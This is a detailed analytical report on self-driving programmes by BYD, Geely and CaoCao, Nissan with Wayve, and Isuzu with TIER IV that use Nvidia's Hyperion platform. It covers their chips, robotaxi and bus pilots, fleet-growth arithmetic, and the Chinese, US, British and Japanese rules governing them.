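On 2 December 2026 BYD announced that it had a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, the usual top speed limit on Chinese motorways. A fleet of Denza N9 SUVs had started testing on 30 November. BYD says it developed the chips, the algorithms and the vehicle's electronic architecture itself, and that the system has ten layers of backup across sensing, computing, control and the parts that move the car (凤凰网科技's *比亚迪拿下时速120公里L3测试牌照，腾势N9已上路实测* (2026)). BYD mentioned neither Nvidia nor the A3, the only driving chip of its own that it has announced.

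Level 3 driving is harder at higher speeds because the car has to detect and respond to hazards from further away. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, most recently worked at up to 95 km/h, according to Matta in *BYD gegen Mercedes*. Mercedes has dropped the system from its new S-Class. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 60% more room to stop at 120 km/h than at 95 km/h. If a car at 120 km/h gives its driver ten seconds to take over, it travels a third of a kilometre in that time.

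BYD doesn't expect to sell the system soon. In October, Yang Dongsheng, a senior vice president who runs its institute for new vehicle technology, said Level 3 could arrive in 2028 and more advanced automation one or two years later, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

It is unclear what the second step would be. According to 21世纪经济报道's *比亚迪杨冬生：限定场景L3有望2028年量产* (2026), Yang distinguished Level 3, which works only in set conditions, from Levels 4 and 5, which he described as unrestricted. Under the SAE definitions only Level 5 is unrestricted, so a robotaxi confined to one district could count as Level 4 but would not meet Yang's description. His forecast is a poor guide to when BYD's Hyperion programme might produce a vehicle.

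### How China approves Levels 3 and 4

A test permit is an early step. For Level 3, the route from testing to general sale looks like this:

| Step | What it allows | Who has got there |
|---|---|---|
| Road-test licence | The company can run its own test cars on public roads | BYD, in Shenzhen in July 2023 and at 120 km/h in 2026 |
| Place in the national pilot | The company can work with several ministries towards approval and road use | BYD, among the first companies chosen in 2024 |
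| Approval of a particular model | That model can use Level 3 on the road under the conditions of its approval | One model each from Changan and BAIC, in December 2025 |
| General legislation | Carmakers can offer self-driving features to the public more widely | Nobody yet; BYD expects the law as soon as 2027 |

快科技's *芯片、算法、整车架构全栈自研！比亚迪拿下时速120公里L3自动驾驶测试牌照* (2026) points out that the new permit does not let ordinary owners use BYD's Level 3 system. BYD still needs approval for the car. BYD had been in the pilot since 2024, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave its first Level 3 approvals to two rivals.

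Robotaxis, which are Level 4, expand city by city. A company tests in one city, obtains a licence there for "demonstration operation" (a trial service in part of the city), and must seek permission again to expand elsewhere. The electric carmaker XPeng recently obtained such a licence in Guangzhou for its robotaxi brand. It plans to run the trial with nobody in the driver's seat in some districts by the end of 2026, according to 黄 (2026), in *智界第20万辆整车下线，鸿蒙智行推出新一代巨鲸电池平台*.

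XPeng's robotaxi uses four of the company's own Turing chips, totaling 3,000 TOPS, and cameras without lidar. It is the closest thing in China to a test of whether a carmaker needs Nvidia for Level 4, and so far Guangzhou has been willing to license a car without Nvidia. BYD's announced permits are all for Level 3.

### Why Chinese carmakers design their own chips

BYD came late to this. Three smaller rivals had already put driving chips of their own into cars:

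| Carmaker | Chip | Use in cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nio | Shenji NX9031 | Since March 2025 |
| XPeng | Turing | Since July 2025; in nearly all its main models by April 2026 |
| Li Auto | M100 | In an SUV launched in 2026 |
| BYD | Xuanji A3 | First car shown in November 2026 |

Cost is one reason for automakers to develop their own chips. Nio spent more than $300 million on Nvidia chips in 2024, its chairman said in Caixin. Its finance chief said in June 2025 that the company's own chip cut costs by about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,480) per car. Huxiu puts the annual saving at more than 1.8 billion yuan, which implies about 180,000 cars a year at that per-car saving.

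BYD cannot expect that saving on every one of the 4.6 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars it sold in 2025. The cheapest, the Seagull, starts at 69,800 yuan. The whole God's Eye upgrade costs 12,000 yuan, which Wang said covers only BYD's costs, and the chip is just one part of it, so BYD could not save 10,000 yuan on the chip alone. But saving even 1,000 yuan per car on a million cars would come to a billion yuan a year. BYD has reason to want that money, since its first-quarter profit in 2026 fell by 55%, and by April its sales had fallen year on year for eight months in a row.

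A carmaker also needs high sales volume to afford its own chip, because designing one costs much the same whether it goes into ten thousand cars or a million. BYD easily has that volume. A small carmaker may find that its chip is out of date by the time it reaches a car, since development takes two years or more. Buying from Nvidia is cheaper for such a company because Nvidia spreads its design costs over many customers.

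The other reason is control, because a carmaker that designs both the chip and the driving software can fit them to each other and does not have to wait for a supplier's next product.

### Does BYD still need Nvidia?

BYD could keep Nvidia for some brands, for exports or for robotaxis while using the A3 elsewhere. It has always mixed suppliers, and 虎嗅 expects most Chinese carmakers to go on combining bought chips with their own. Sood (2026), in *Tesla’s arch rival has already won at charging tech*, also reports that BYD is not yet abandoning outside partners. BYD has not made clear whether the A3 can run driving systems from suppliers such as Momenta. If it can't, cars with those systems will need another company's chip. A carmaker with its own chip can also press Nvidia for a lower price, so BYD would have a reason to develop the A3 even if it meant to remain a customer.

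Alternatively, BYD may be replacing Nvidia in stages. *BYD's Xuanji A3 signals a strategic move into high-performance autonomy silicon*, from S&P's automotive analysis service AutoTechInsight, cautiously supports this reading. It forecasts that the A3 will "progressively displace a portion" of Nvidia's content in BYD's high-performance systems. It also describes the A3 as a break from BYD's earlier in-house chips, which were only for cheap cars.

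The order in which BYD is introducing the A3 also suggests that the chip will replace Nvidia hardware. Yangwang and Denza, the brands due to get it first, are the ones whose cars had the most Nvidia hardware. BYD's switch could be quick, since XPeng moved nearly all its main models to its own chip within nine months of putting it in its first cars.

For driver assistance and Level 3 in China, replacement by stages is the better-supported reading. The case for keeping Nvidia in export models is weaker than it looks, because BYD chose Abu Dhabi to launch the first car due to carry the A3 and is giving it a separate name for overseas markets. (The largest market where an American platform might have helped, the United States, has rules that keep Chinese connected cars out.)

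It is harder to tell whether BYD will use Hyperion in robotaxis. Nvidia's announcement was specifically about Level 4, and BYD may want a platform that other developers' driving software already runs on. But BYD says the A3 supports Level 4 too, and the only public evidence that it plans to use Hyperion for Level 4 is still the sentence in Nvidia's March announcement.

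## Geely and the EVA Cab robotaxi

Geely has said more about its Hyperion plans than BYD has. On 18 March 2026, two days after Nvidia's announcement, Geely (2026) said it would work with partners to "develop and commercialize Robotaxis" on the platform. Five weeks later, at the Beijing motor show, it unveiled the EVA Cab, a robotaxi prototype with Nvidia chips. The EVA Cab seems to be the robotaxi Geely had promised, though Geely does not appear to have confirmed this.

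### Who does what

Geely Auto, which sold about three million cars in 2025, engineers and builds the vehicle. AFARI Technology, a Chinese company that develops driving software with Geely, supplies G-ASD (Geely Afari Smart Driving). CaoCao Mobility, the Geely group's ride-hailing company, will run the service. It helped define the car using its experience running large fleets, according to Gasgoo's *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Engineering Prototype Rolls Off the Line* (2026). Nvidia and Qualcomm supply the chips.

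Geely calls its driver-assistance system G-ASD and the robotaxi's software G-ASD L4. The top driver-assistance version, H9, has five lidars and two Thor chips with a combined 1,400 TOPS. That hardware is already enough for Level 3, according to ChinaEVHome's *Geely Deepens AI Partnership with Nvidia* (2026).

Geely said in March that G-ASD would integrate Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models, NuRec simulation software and Cosmos models, which generate artificial training scenes. The company said the purpose was to make development, simulation and validation more efficient. That is mostly data-centre work, so AFARI's software would still drive the car.

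### Inside the EVA Cab

Geely designed the EVA Cab for driverless use, whereas most robotaxis are ordinary cars with sensors and computers added. It has no steering wheel or other conventional driving controls, Zhao Chenhui, technology chief of CaoCao's self-driving unit, told 王 in *从无人驾驶到无人运营，Robotaxi开始重算商业账*. Passengers get in through electric sliding doors and sit facing each other. A machine can swap the battery. CaoCao's chief executive, Gong Xin, said the simplified cabin makes passengers less likely to leave things behind, according to The Standard's *Geely's Caocao to deploy thousands of fully customised robotaxis in 2027*.

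The EVA Cab has no steering wheel, so a safety operator inside the car can't take over in the usual way. CaoCao therefore has to develop its service with other vehicles first. Zhao said that in 2026 the company was using its existing robotaxis to test the driving, passenger handling and dispatching, and would apply the results to the EVA Cab.

Geely (2026) claims the car has a lidar with 2,160 lines, 25.92 million points per second and a range of up to 600 metres. The lines are rows of measurements stacked from the bottom of the view to the top. That is 12,000 points per line each second, or 1,200 per sweep if the lidar sweeps ten times a second. More points make it easier to recognise a small object, such as a tyre in the road. The range matters less to a city taxi, which would need 43 seconds to cover 600 metres at 50 km/h. Maximum ranges also usually assume a reflective target, and a pedestrian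 in dark clothes returns much less light.

Geely claims more than 3,000 TOPS of computing power from three chips: an "NVIDIA SuperChip", a Thor U and a Qualcomm Snapdragon 8397. The figure is hard to interpret because Geely does not give the precision or each chip's share. Thor U, the slower version of Thor, provides 700 TOPS at 8-bit precision. If Geely's total is also 8-bit, the other two chips would have to supply more than 2,300 TOPS between them.

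"SuperChip" may just mean a full-speed Thor, since Nvidia used the word for Thor when it announced the chip in 2022. Adding Thor's 4-bit rating of 2,000 to the Thor U's 8-bit rating of 700 gives 2,700, and the Qualcomm chip could bring the total past 3,000, but that sum would mix two precisions. At 8-bit, the two Nvidia chips would total 1,700 TOPS, less than the 2,000 in a full Hyperion car.

Some of the total may not go to driving, because Qualcomm sells the 8397 mainly for dashboard screens and voice assistants. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists the chip as the 8797, which Qualcomm sells for driving, but Geely's release is the better source on its own car.

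### Is it a Hyperion vehicle?

| | Standard Hyperion | EVA Cab prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Two Thors | "NVIDIA SuperChip", Thor U and Qualcomm 8397 |
| Claimed speed | 2,000 TOPS at 8-bit | Over 3,000 TOPS, precision not given |
| Lidar | One | A 2,160-line system, number of units not given |
| Driving software | Nvidia's or another developer's | AFARI's G-ASD L4 |
| Safety software | Halos OS | Not named |

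Neither Geely's release on the EVA Cab nor its March statement on Hyperion mentions both the vehicle and the platform. Nvidia has not connected the two either, and its June update on Hyperion does not mention Geely.

The differences in the table are inconclusive because Nvidia lets carmakers change Hyperion's chips and sensors. The prototype's hardware was also uncertain at its launch. *Geely reveals China's first in-house L4 robotaxi prototype at Auto China 2026* (Ian, 2026) described the prototype as having the H9 equipment, with two Thors and 1,400 TOPS.

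The EVA Cab is probably one of the vehicles Geely meant in March, since it is a robotaxi, has Nvidia chips and appeared soon afterwards. Geely's reference to "ecosystem partners" could also cover the GXR, a robotaxi that Farizon, the group's commercial-vehicle brand, builds for the developer WeRide. Farizon and WeRide planned to deliver 2,000 upgraded cars by the third quarter of 2026.

### The pilots in Hangzhou and Suzhou

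CaoCao's robotaxis on the road are an earlier model, which it calls its second generation. The fleet has grown steadily:

| Date in 2026 | Robotaxis | Where |
|---|---|---|
| February | 100 | Hangzhou alone |
| End of June | 140 | All locations |
| Late October | Over 200 | Six cities |
| Early December | Over 250 | Seven cities and areas |

The June count comes from *曹操出行2026年上半年业绩公布* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the October count from *曹操出行在苏州探索打造AI全场景智能通行体系* (杨, 2026), and the latest from *曹操出行亮相浙江智慧交通博览会 第二代Robotaxi加速落地苏杭* (证券时报, 2026). CaoCao's updates give the number of cars and cities but not rides, so they give little idea of how much the public uses the service. In August, *营收破百亿元、亏损连续收窄！曹操出行中报出炉* (孙, 2026) still described the cars as in test operation.

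On 1 April, CaoCao became the first company permitted to test in Hangzhou without a safety operator. It announced on 27 July that the tests had started. The cars run between fixed stops in the city's Binjiang district while staff monitor them remotely and can help when something goes wrong, according to Gasgoo's *CaoCao Mobility Officially Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing* (2026). In November, CaoCao demonstrated a car with an empty driver's seat at a conference in Wuzhen, a nearby town.

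Most of CaoCao's 250 cars probably still carry a safety operator. The July trial was deliberately small, and the company has not said how many cars take part in such tests. In December, its next step in both Hangzhou and Suzhou was still to verify that the cars could operate without staff. Even when the driver's seat is empty, an employee may be sitting in another seat.

Hangzhou had its 100 cars before Nvidia's March announcement. The pilots show that the Geely group can run a small robotaxi fleet, but they are not evidence that Hyperion helped.

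### From 250 cars to 100,000

In April, Gong said CaoCao would deploy thousands of robotaxis in 2027. The EVA Cab would start in Abu Dhabi, Hong Kong and five mainland Chinese cities, with large-scale delivery from 2028 and a fleet of 100,000 by 2030, according to Reuters' *Geely’s Caocao to deploy thousands of fully customised robotaxis in 2027*. He also predicted that only three or four robotaxi companies would remain in China by then.

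Going from 250 cars at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2030 means multiplying the fleet by 400 in four years. The fourth root of 400 is about 4.5, so the fleet would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year:

| End of year | Robotaxis at steady growth |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 250 |
| 2027 | 1,100 |
| 2028 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 22,400 |
| 2030 | 100,000 |

If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the fleet would have to grow more than sevenfold each year. CaoCao's Chinese statements refer to cumulative deployments, which could include retired cars, so the working fleet might be smaller than 100,000.

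Baidu, which runs one of China's largest robotaxi services, aimed to grow its fleet from fewer than 1,000 cars to more than 3,000 during 2026. CaoCao would have to grow faster than that for four years in a row.

Geely could build the cars, since even the 78,000 that steady growth requires in 2030 would be less than 3% of its 2025 sales. Paying for them and keeping them busy would be harder. Some rivals share the cost of vehicles with partners, but CaoCao puts them on the road itself, which takes more capital. Gong has not given the EVA Cab's price, but at an assumed 100,000 yuan each (about $14,800), 100,000 cars would cost 10 billion yuan. That is close to CaoCao's revenue for the first half of 2026, 10.3 billion yuan, on which it made an adjusted loss of about 3%.

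Demand is another constraint. 王 reports that the Chinese robotaxi developer Pony.ai broke even per car in Shenzhen in February, with each car averaging 23 rides a day. At that rate, 100,000 cars would need 2.3 million rides a day. CaoCao's break-even point could differ, since fares and costs vary by city. Zhao expects cars with and without drivers to work side by side for a long time, partly because robotaxis can't serve every trip.

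### What had happened by December 2026

No EVA Cab was in service by early December. CaoCao and Geely built the first engineering prototype in October, which moved the project from early development to testing for production. Ian reported in April that production would start in the first half of 2027. CaoCao has since said only "2027", which could mean a delay but doesn't confirm one. The first cars are now due in Hangzhou and Suzhou.

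CaoCao's Abu Dhabi deadline is the one most clearly at risk. In June the company agreed with K2, a technology group owned by the Abu Dhabi government, to start tests and put its first robotaxis there within the year, according to 财经网's *曹操出行与K2集团达成合作，计划年内于阿布扎比投放首批Robotaxi车辆* (2026). With less than a month of the year left, CaoCao does not appear to have announced that any have arrived. On 25 November it signed a preliminary agreement to explore tests in another emirate, Ras Al Khaimah, according to Monika's *CaoCao Inc. partners with RAKTA to pilot autonomous mobility services* (2026).

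CaoCao's plan for a robotaxi service in Hong Kong is less definite than it suggested in June, when it said it would launch one. Its agreement with Octopus, the city's main payment-card company, starts with a joint venture in ordinary ride-hailing, and the two will only "explore" robotaxis, according to 证券时报's *发布RoboX战略，落子香港，曹操出行加速AI转型和全球化布局* (2026).

AFARI may not supply the driving software everywhere. CaoCao has also partnered with May Mobility, an American developer, for possible pilots in Europe and other markets. Nvidia has opened Hyperion to May Mobility's software, among others, so a shared platform could make it easier to change the software for a particular market. CaoCao has not said it plans to do this.

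### American rules on Chinese cars and Nvidia chips

A Chinese robotaxi with Nvidia chips is subject to US rules on importing cars and on exporting chips to China.

The US Commerce Department issued its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. From model year 2027, it bans passenger cars if the software that connects them to outside networks, or that drives them at Level 3 or above, comes from a company under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. A similar ban on connection hardware, such as mobile modems, follows in model year 2030.

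From model year 2027, the rule also bars manufacturers under Chinese control from selling connected cars in the United States without special authorisation, even if they build the cars there. This applies to Geely's own brands and to Volvo Cars, which is part of the wider group.

The EVA Cab would fail the rule because of both its software and its maker. Replacing AFARI's software with Nvidia's would solve only the first problem. The rule does not cover driving chips, so using Thor does not affect compliance. Waymo imported vans from the group's Zeekr brand and fitted its own self-driving and communications equipment in the United States. That arrangement gives Geely some business as a vehicle builder, but it does not give Geely a way to bring a car that runs AFARI's software into the country.

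The Commerce Department's October 2023 rules for chips going to China use a score equal to the chip's speed in TOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips not meant for data centres come under these controls at a score of 4,800. A full-speed Thor would appear to exceed that, with a score of 8,000 (1,000 TOPS × 8 bits or 2,000 TOPS × 4 bits).

However, advertised speeds often assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a neural network, which doubles the rating. The export score does not count this shortcut, but Nvidia's ratings for the robotics version of Thor do. If the car version's ratings do too, the full-speed Thor scores about 4,000 and the Thor U about 2,800, both under the limit. An exporter can still use an exception for chips above the limit that are not meant for data centres, after notifying the department. Geely's "SuperChip" cannot be scored until Geely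 identifies it.

Export controls are stricter for the data-centre chips that train driving software than for car chips. Geely said in March that it plans to use Nvidia's AI supercomputing platform, so the controls could slow the development of G-ASD even while Thor remains available for the cars. The US government could also tighten the limit for car chips. Geely would then have to fit another computer in the EVA Cab, and AFARI would have to adapt and retest its software.

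## Nissan, with driving software from Wayve

In March, Nvidia described Nissan's Level 4 programme as "powered by Wayve software", but it named no driving-software supplier for BYD or Geely. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, makes driving software for other companies' vehicles. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, Wayve (2026) said that it and Nissan would exhibit a robotaxi prototype, an electric Nissan Leaf built on Hyperion, at the conference.

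Nissan is also using Wayve's software for driver assistance in the cars it sells to the public. That is a separate product with its own hardware and schedule, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

### One network from sensors to driving

Many self-driving systems split the work among several programs. One finds the cars and pedestrians, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path around them. Engineers decide what each program passes to the next, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

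Wayve's system is "end-to-end", which means that one trained network takes in the sensor data and decides how to drive. In its simplest form, the training works like this:

1. The network receives sensor data from a moment when a human was driving.
2. It proposes a path.
3. The training software measures how far that path is from the one the human took.
4. It adjusts the whole network slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process with millions of other moments.

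Because training adjusts every part of the network towards the same goal, the network can learn to use details that no engineer thought to list, such as how a pedestrian leans before stepping off the kerb. Wayve says its system also learns how traffic situations develop and how other road users will respond to what the car does. Copying recorded drives can't fully teach that, because a recording shows only how people responded to the human driver.

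Wayve's software works out where the lanes are from what the car's sensors detect. It does not rely on high-definition maps, which store the position of lanes, kerbs and signals to within centimetres. Waymo, by contrast, maps a city in detail before it offers rides there. Such a map can include a stop line that is hidden behind a lorry, which Wayve's software would not detect. But someone has to make the map and keep it up to date, and if roadworks move a lane overnight, the map is wrong until it is corrected.

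The main advantage of Wayve's software is that it can move to a new city or car with less preparation. The company has made test drives in more than 500 cities across 70 countries, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how often a human had to step in. The evidence that the software can move between vehicles is firmer, because it already runs in two Nissan models and a Ford.

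### What is harder to verify

If a system of separate programs fails to brake for a cyclist, engineers can check whether it missed the cyclist, misjudged where the cyclist was going or planned badly. They can then test the faulty program on its own. A single network may have no step that outputs "cyclist", which makes the cause harder to find.

Developers can train the network to produce extra outputs for people to read, such as the objects it has detected or a sentence about its decision. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write such explanations, and Wayve's LINGO research project uses language to train and explain driving models. Alpamayo 1.5's path turned out to depend very little on its explanations, so Wayve's software would need a separate test of whether its driving depends on the explanations it gives.

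Retraining the network to improve merging can also change how the car behaves at crossings, because the same network handles both, so the developer has to repeat tests that the previous version passed. Simulation makes this cheaper, and Wayve has built a model called GAIA that generates realistic driving video for the purpose. Someone still has to check that the generated traffic behaves like real traffic.

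Without a specification to check the network against, much of the evidence has to be statistical. Suppose that serious crashes happen at random, on average once every *N* kilometres. The chance of driving *D* kilometres without one is then

P = e^(−D/N)

For this chance to fall below 5%, *D* must be about three times *N*. To show with 95% confidence that serious crashes happen less than once in 10 million kilometres, a developer would need to drive about 30 million kilometres without one. A fleet of 50 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would take eight years to cover that distance, and by then the developer would have retrained the network many times.

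Any driving system with large learned parts has some of these problems, but they are greater when a single network handles the whole driving task.

### Two products with the same software supplier

Nissan and Wayve announced their driver-assistance agreements on 10 December 2025. Wayve's software will go into the next generation of ProPILOT, Nissan's driver-assistance system. It will let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Nissan plans to offer it on models from small cars to luxury vehicles, according to Jiji Press' *Nissan’s Next Driver Assist to Be Available across Lineup* (2025). The driver must still watch the road, so the system is Level 2.

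| | Driver assistance | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Elgrand minivan first, then other models | Leaf |
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | A safety operator at first, and later nobody |
| Sensors on the prototype | 11 cameras, 5 radars, 1 lidar | Cameras on all sides, surround and forward radar, forward lidar |
| First use | Japan, by March 2028 | Tokyo pilot, planned for late 2026 |
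| Number of vehicles | Not announced | Not announced |

Nissan demonstrated the driver-assistance prototypes, which were electric Ariyas, in central Tokyo. A full Hyperion car has three more cameras and four more radars than the prototypes, going by the sensor counts in S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation*. Just Auto reports that the prototypes combined Wayve's software with Ground Truth Perception, Nissan's own lidar-based system for detecting what is around the car.

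Nissan first said it would launch the system in fiscal 2027 (April 2027 to March 2028). It has since chosen the Elgrand as the first model and set the end of that fiscal year as the deadline, according to Just Auto's *Nissan unveils new product strategy to increase competitiveness*. The new Elgrand was due in summer 2026, so its first buyers will not get Wayve's software with the car. After Japan, Nissan plans to take the system to the United States and other markets.

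Nissan's closest thing to a volume target is its plan to put AI driving technology in 90% of its vehicles. *Nissan to Equip 90 Pct of Its Vehicles with AI Driving Tech* reports that the plan is part of the company's long-term vision, from April 2026, which also calls for cutting its range from 56 models to 45. If the 90% refers to models, about 40 would have the technology. It is not clear how many would use Wayve's software, or by when.

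For some years, driver assistance will probably put Wayve's software in far more Nissans than the robotaxi will. Those cars could also supply driving data that helps the robotaxi. But a system can be good enough to sell with a driver as backup and still be far from safe without one. Nvidia's announcement covered only the Level 4 programme, so ProPILOT cars sold in the future should not count as Hyperion robotaxis.

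### How much of Hyperion is in the Leaf

Of the vehicles that BYD, Geely and Nissan have shown, the Leaf prototype has the clearest link to Hyperion. Wayve says it is built on the platform's "reference compute and sensor architecture", with two Thor chips, DriveOS and Halos. Its number of chips and types of long-range sensor match the full Hyperion design.

Wayve did not say how many cameras and radars the Leaf has, and its list has no ultrasonic sensors, so the car may not have the full standard set. The prototype can also carry extra long-range sensors for collecting data and checking the system, but later cars may not have them.

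Nissan is responsible for the vehicle. According to Wayve, it is developing a Leaf with "fully redundant systems". Those should include the backup steering and brakes that Hyperion leaves to the carmaker. Nissan also plans to add screens and a way for passengers to communicate with the service. This work was still under way in March, so the exhibited car was not a finished robotaxi.

Wayve said the Tokyo pilot would use this prototype vehicle. In September, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026) still described the Leafs due in Tokyo as running on Hyperion hardware. Nissan could change the details before the cars carry passengers.

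### The Tokyo pilot

Wayve, Uber and Nissan signed a memorandum of understanding a few days before Nvidia's conference. They agreed to begin preparing for a pilot in Tokyo by late 2026, in which riders would book Leafs through Uber and each car would have a trained safety operator, according to Barchart's *Wayve, Uber and Nissan announce collaboration on robotaxis*. Wayve had been testing in Japan since early 2025. The pilot is separate from Uber's plan to put cars with Nvidia's own driving software in 28 cities.

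The taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu has since joined. Japanese rules require a licensed taxi company to run passenger services, so Uber cannot put the cars on its app without one. Just Auto reports that Hinomaru Kotsu will be the authorised operator and will charge, clean, inspect and maintain the cars. Its drivers will sit behind the wheel as safety operators.

The pilot does not appear to have begun. News On Japan reported on 4 September that Wayve still planned to start it by the end of the year. As of early December, with less than four weeks left, none of the partners seems to have announced a first ride, a fleet size or a service area.

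If the pilot starts on time, the cars will still have Hinomaru Kotsu drivers in them. Before the cars can run without drivers, the transport ministry must approve the automated driving system and the conditions in which it may operate, and Tokyo's public safety commission must permit Level 4 operation. The partners have not given a date for either step.

They will face competition from Waymo, the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi-app company GO, which have formally agreed to prepare a driverless commercial service in Tokyo for 2027, according to ケータイ Watch's *Waymoの無人タクシー、東京で2027年商用化へ* (2026). Waymo already runs driverless services in the United States, while Wayve has not yet opened one anywhere.

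### The London service

Members of the public first rode in cars driven by Wayve's software in London, where Wayve and Uber opened a service with electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es on 3 September 2026. Customers who order an ordinary Uber may be offered one of these cars at no extra cost, and can switch to another car before it arrives. Wayve (2026) said the cars go anywhere in London except the airports. A driver licensed by Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, sits behind the wheel, ready to take over.

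Lewis reported that more than 140,000 people had opted in by the launch, though that number reflects interest in the service, not how many people have ridden in it. Uber and Wayve described the fleet only as a "small number" of cars.

In May, *UK Self-Driving Leap* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the London trial would use Leafs. The plan may have changed since then, or the report may have been wrong. Uber and Wayve do not appear to have explained the discrepancy. Leafs are now due to join Uber's network in Tokyo first, with no announced date for London.

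The London service is good evidence that Wayve's software can handle ordinary taxi trips under supervision. Passengers choose the destinations, and the area is large and complicated. CaoCao's driverless tests in Hangzhou run between fixed stops in one district, which is an easier driving task. But CaoCao has tested without a safety operator, while Wayve's London cars always have one.

How close the software is to driving alone depends on how often the operators intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't. Uber and Wayve do not appear to have published either. A low crash count would not show that the software can drive alone, because it would reflect the operators' skill as well as the software's.

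For Nissan, the service is even weaker evidence. It can show whether passengers accept Wayve's driving, and it produces data that Wayve can use to improve the software for every vehicle. It cannot test the Leaf's backup brakes and steering, how well the car's sensors work where they are mounted, or how the software runs on its two Thors. Wayve designed its software to adapt to different vehicles, but the Leaf will need its own tests to show how well the software adapts to it.

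### What British law requires before the operator can leave

In August, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026) reported that TfL had given the London cars private hire licences, the kind that minicabs have. The law requires a human driver in a private hire vehicle. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Wayve and Uber therefore could not remove the operator under these licences, even if they were sure the software was ready.

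Britain has a separate route for driverless services, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and opened applications for a pilot scheme in May 2026. An operator that obtains a permit under the Act can be exempt from the usual taxi, private hire and bus laws. During the pilot scheme, a service that resembles a taxi needs three decisions before it can run without a driver:

| Decision | Who makes it | What it covers |
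|---|---|---|
| Listing as self-driving | The government, after a technical assessment | Whether the vehicle can safely drive itself |
| Passenger-service permit | The government; its vehicle standards agency, DVSA, runs the scheme | How and where the service may operate |
| Local consent | Every taxi and private hire licensing authority in the area | Whether the service may operate there |

Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told Parliament that the government would assess both the service and the technology before granting a permit, according to TaxiPoint. The law firm Burges Salmon calls the process "evidence‑driven" in *The new GB self driving pilot scheme* and advises companies to talk early to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the government body that approves vehicle types. Operators must also meet cybersecurity requirements. For an end-to-end system, the difficulty of verifying a single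 network will matter most in the technology assessment.

The local consent requirement effectively gives TfL a veto in London. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits local authority and transport body roles* (2026), applies the requirement to any service that would need a taxi or private hire licence if a human were driving. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examined possible criteria for giving consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and passenger safety. It also considered job losses among taxi and private hire drivers.

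In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blames the delay on infighting at TfL and a power struggle at City Hall, as well as technical problems.

The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, although the law allows up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. An operator must apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. An operator with a 12-month permit would therefore have to apply after six to ten months, when it might have little driverless experience to report.

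Popa found that no one had used the permit route when the London service opened, and Uber and Wayve do not appear to have obtained a permit since. A permit for the Mach-E would not automatically cover Nissan's Leaf, which would need its own place on the government's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves.

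## Isuzu and TIER IV's driverless buses

Nvidia's announcement covers projects with four automakers, and only the one with Isuzu, a Japanese truck and bus maker, is for public transport. It uses the Isuzu Erga, a full-size city bus with diesel and electric versions. TIER IV, a Tokyo company, supplies the driving software, and Nvidia supplies the Thor chip. On 17 March 2026, a day after Nvidia's announcement, Isuzu and TIER IV announced "the deployment of Level 4 autonomous buses". As of early December, no Erga appears to have carried passengers without a driver.

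### Japan's shortage of bus drivers

The Nihon Bus Association, the industry's trade body, estimated in 2023 that Japan would be 36,000 bus drivers short in fiscal 2030, with only 93,000 of the 129,000 it would need. Since April 2024, labour rules have required at least nine hours of rest between shifts, up from eight, so some operators need more drivers to run the same timetable.

Operators have responded by cutting services. Saitama City, north of Tokyo, reports that the driver shortage has contributed to the loss of some routes and departures, although people aged 75 and over rely on buses more than any other age group. Hiratsuka (平塚市), about an hour from Tokyo by train, has about 70 bus routes and the same problem, according to the city's project summary. The city wants to automate one loop south of its main station, then the neighbouring routes, and move the drivers to routes north of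 the station.

This only works if a driverless bus needs less than one employee. A bus with an attendant on board to watch the road needs as many staff as an ordinary bus. The larger saving comes from having one person monitor several buses remotely. When awarding subsidies, Japan's transport ministry favours projects that plan to do this.

### Why a bus is both easier and harder than a taxi

Unlike a taxi, which has to cope with any street a passenger chooses, a bus repeats the same few kilometres. Hiratsuka's loop is 4.3 km long and consists mostly of straight roads with separate footways. Hiratsuka City notes that it has three left turns and one right turn. Traffic in Japan keeps to the left, so only the right turn crosses oncoming traffic. The bus company's headquarters is nearby, so staff can reach a stranded bus quickly.

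A city can also adapt a short route for the bus. Hiratsuka City planned to link traffic signals at 12 places to the bus, so that it receives each signal's colour as data instead of depending on its cameras. The city has also built a waiting area for the bus at the station. Doing the same for robotaxis would mean changing roads across a whole city.

Low speeds also help. The Erga that Saitama is testing can reach 80 km/h, but its automated driving is limited to 40 km/h on most of the route and 50 km/h on the rest.

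The vehicle itself is harder to automate. The electric Erga holds 68 people, including the driver, but has only 20 seats, according to EVMagz. Many of its passengers have to stand, and hard braking can throw them to the floor. Once the brakes are on, the distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

where *v* is its speed and *a* is how quickly it slows down. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² in an emergency stops in about 9 metres. A bus that brakes at 1.5 m/s², gently enough for most standing passengers to keep their balance, needs about 41 metres. The software therefore has to recognise hazards much earlier. False alarms are also more dangerous on a bus, because an unnecessary emergency stop can injure people.

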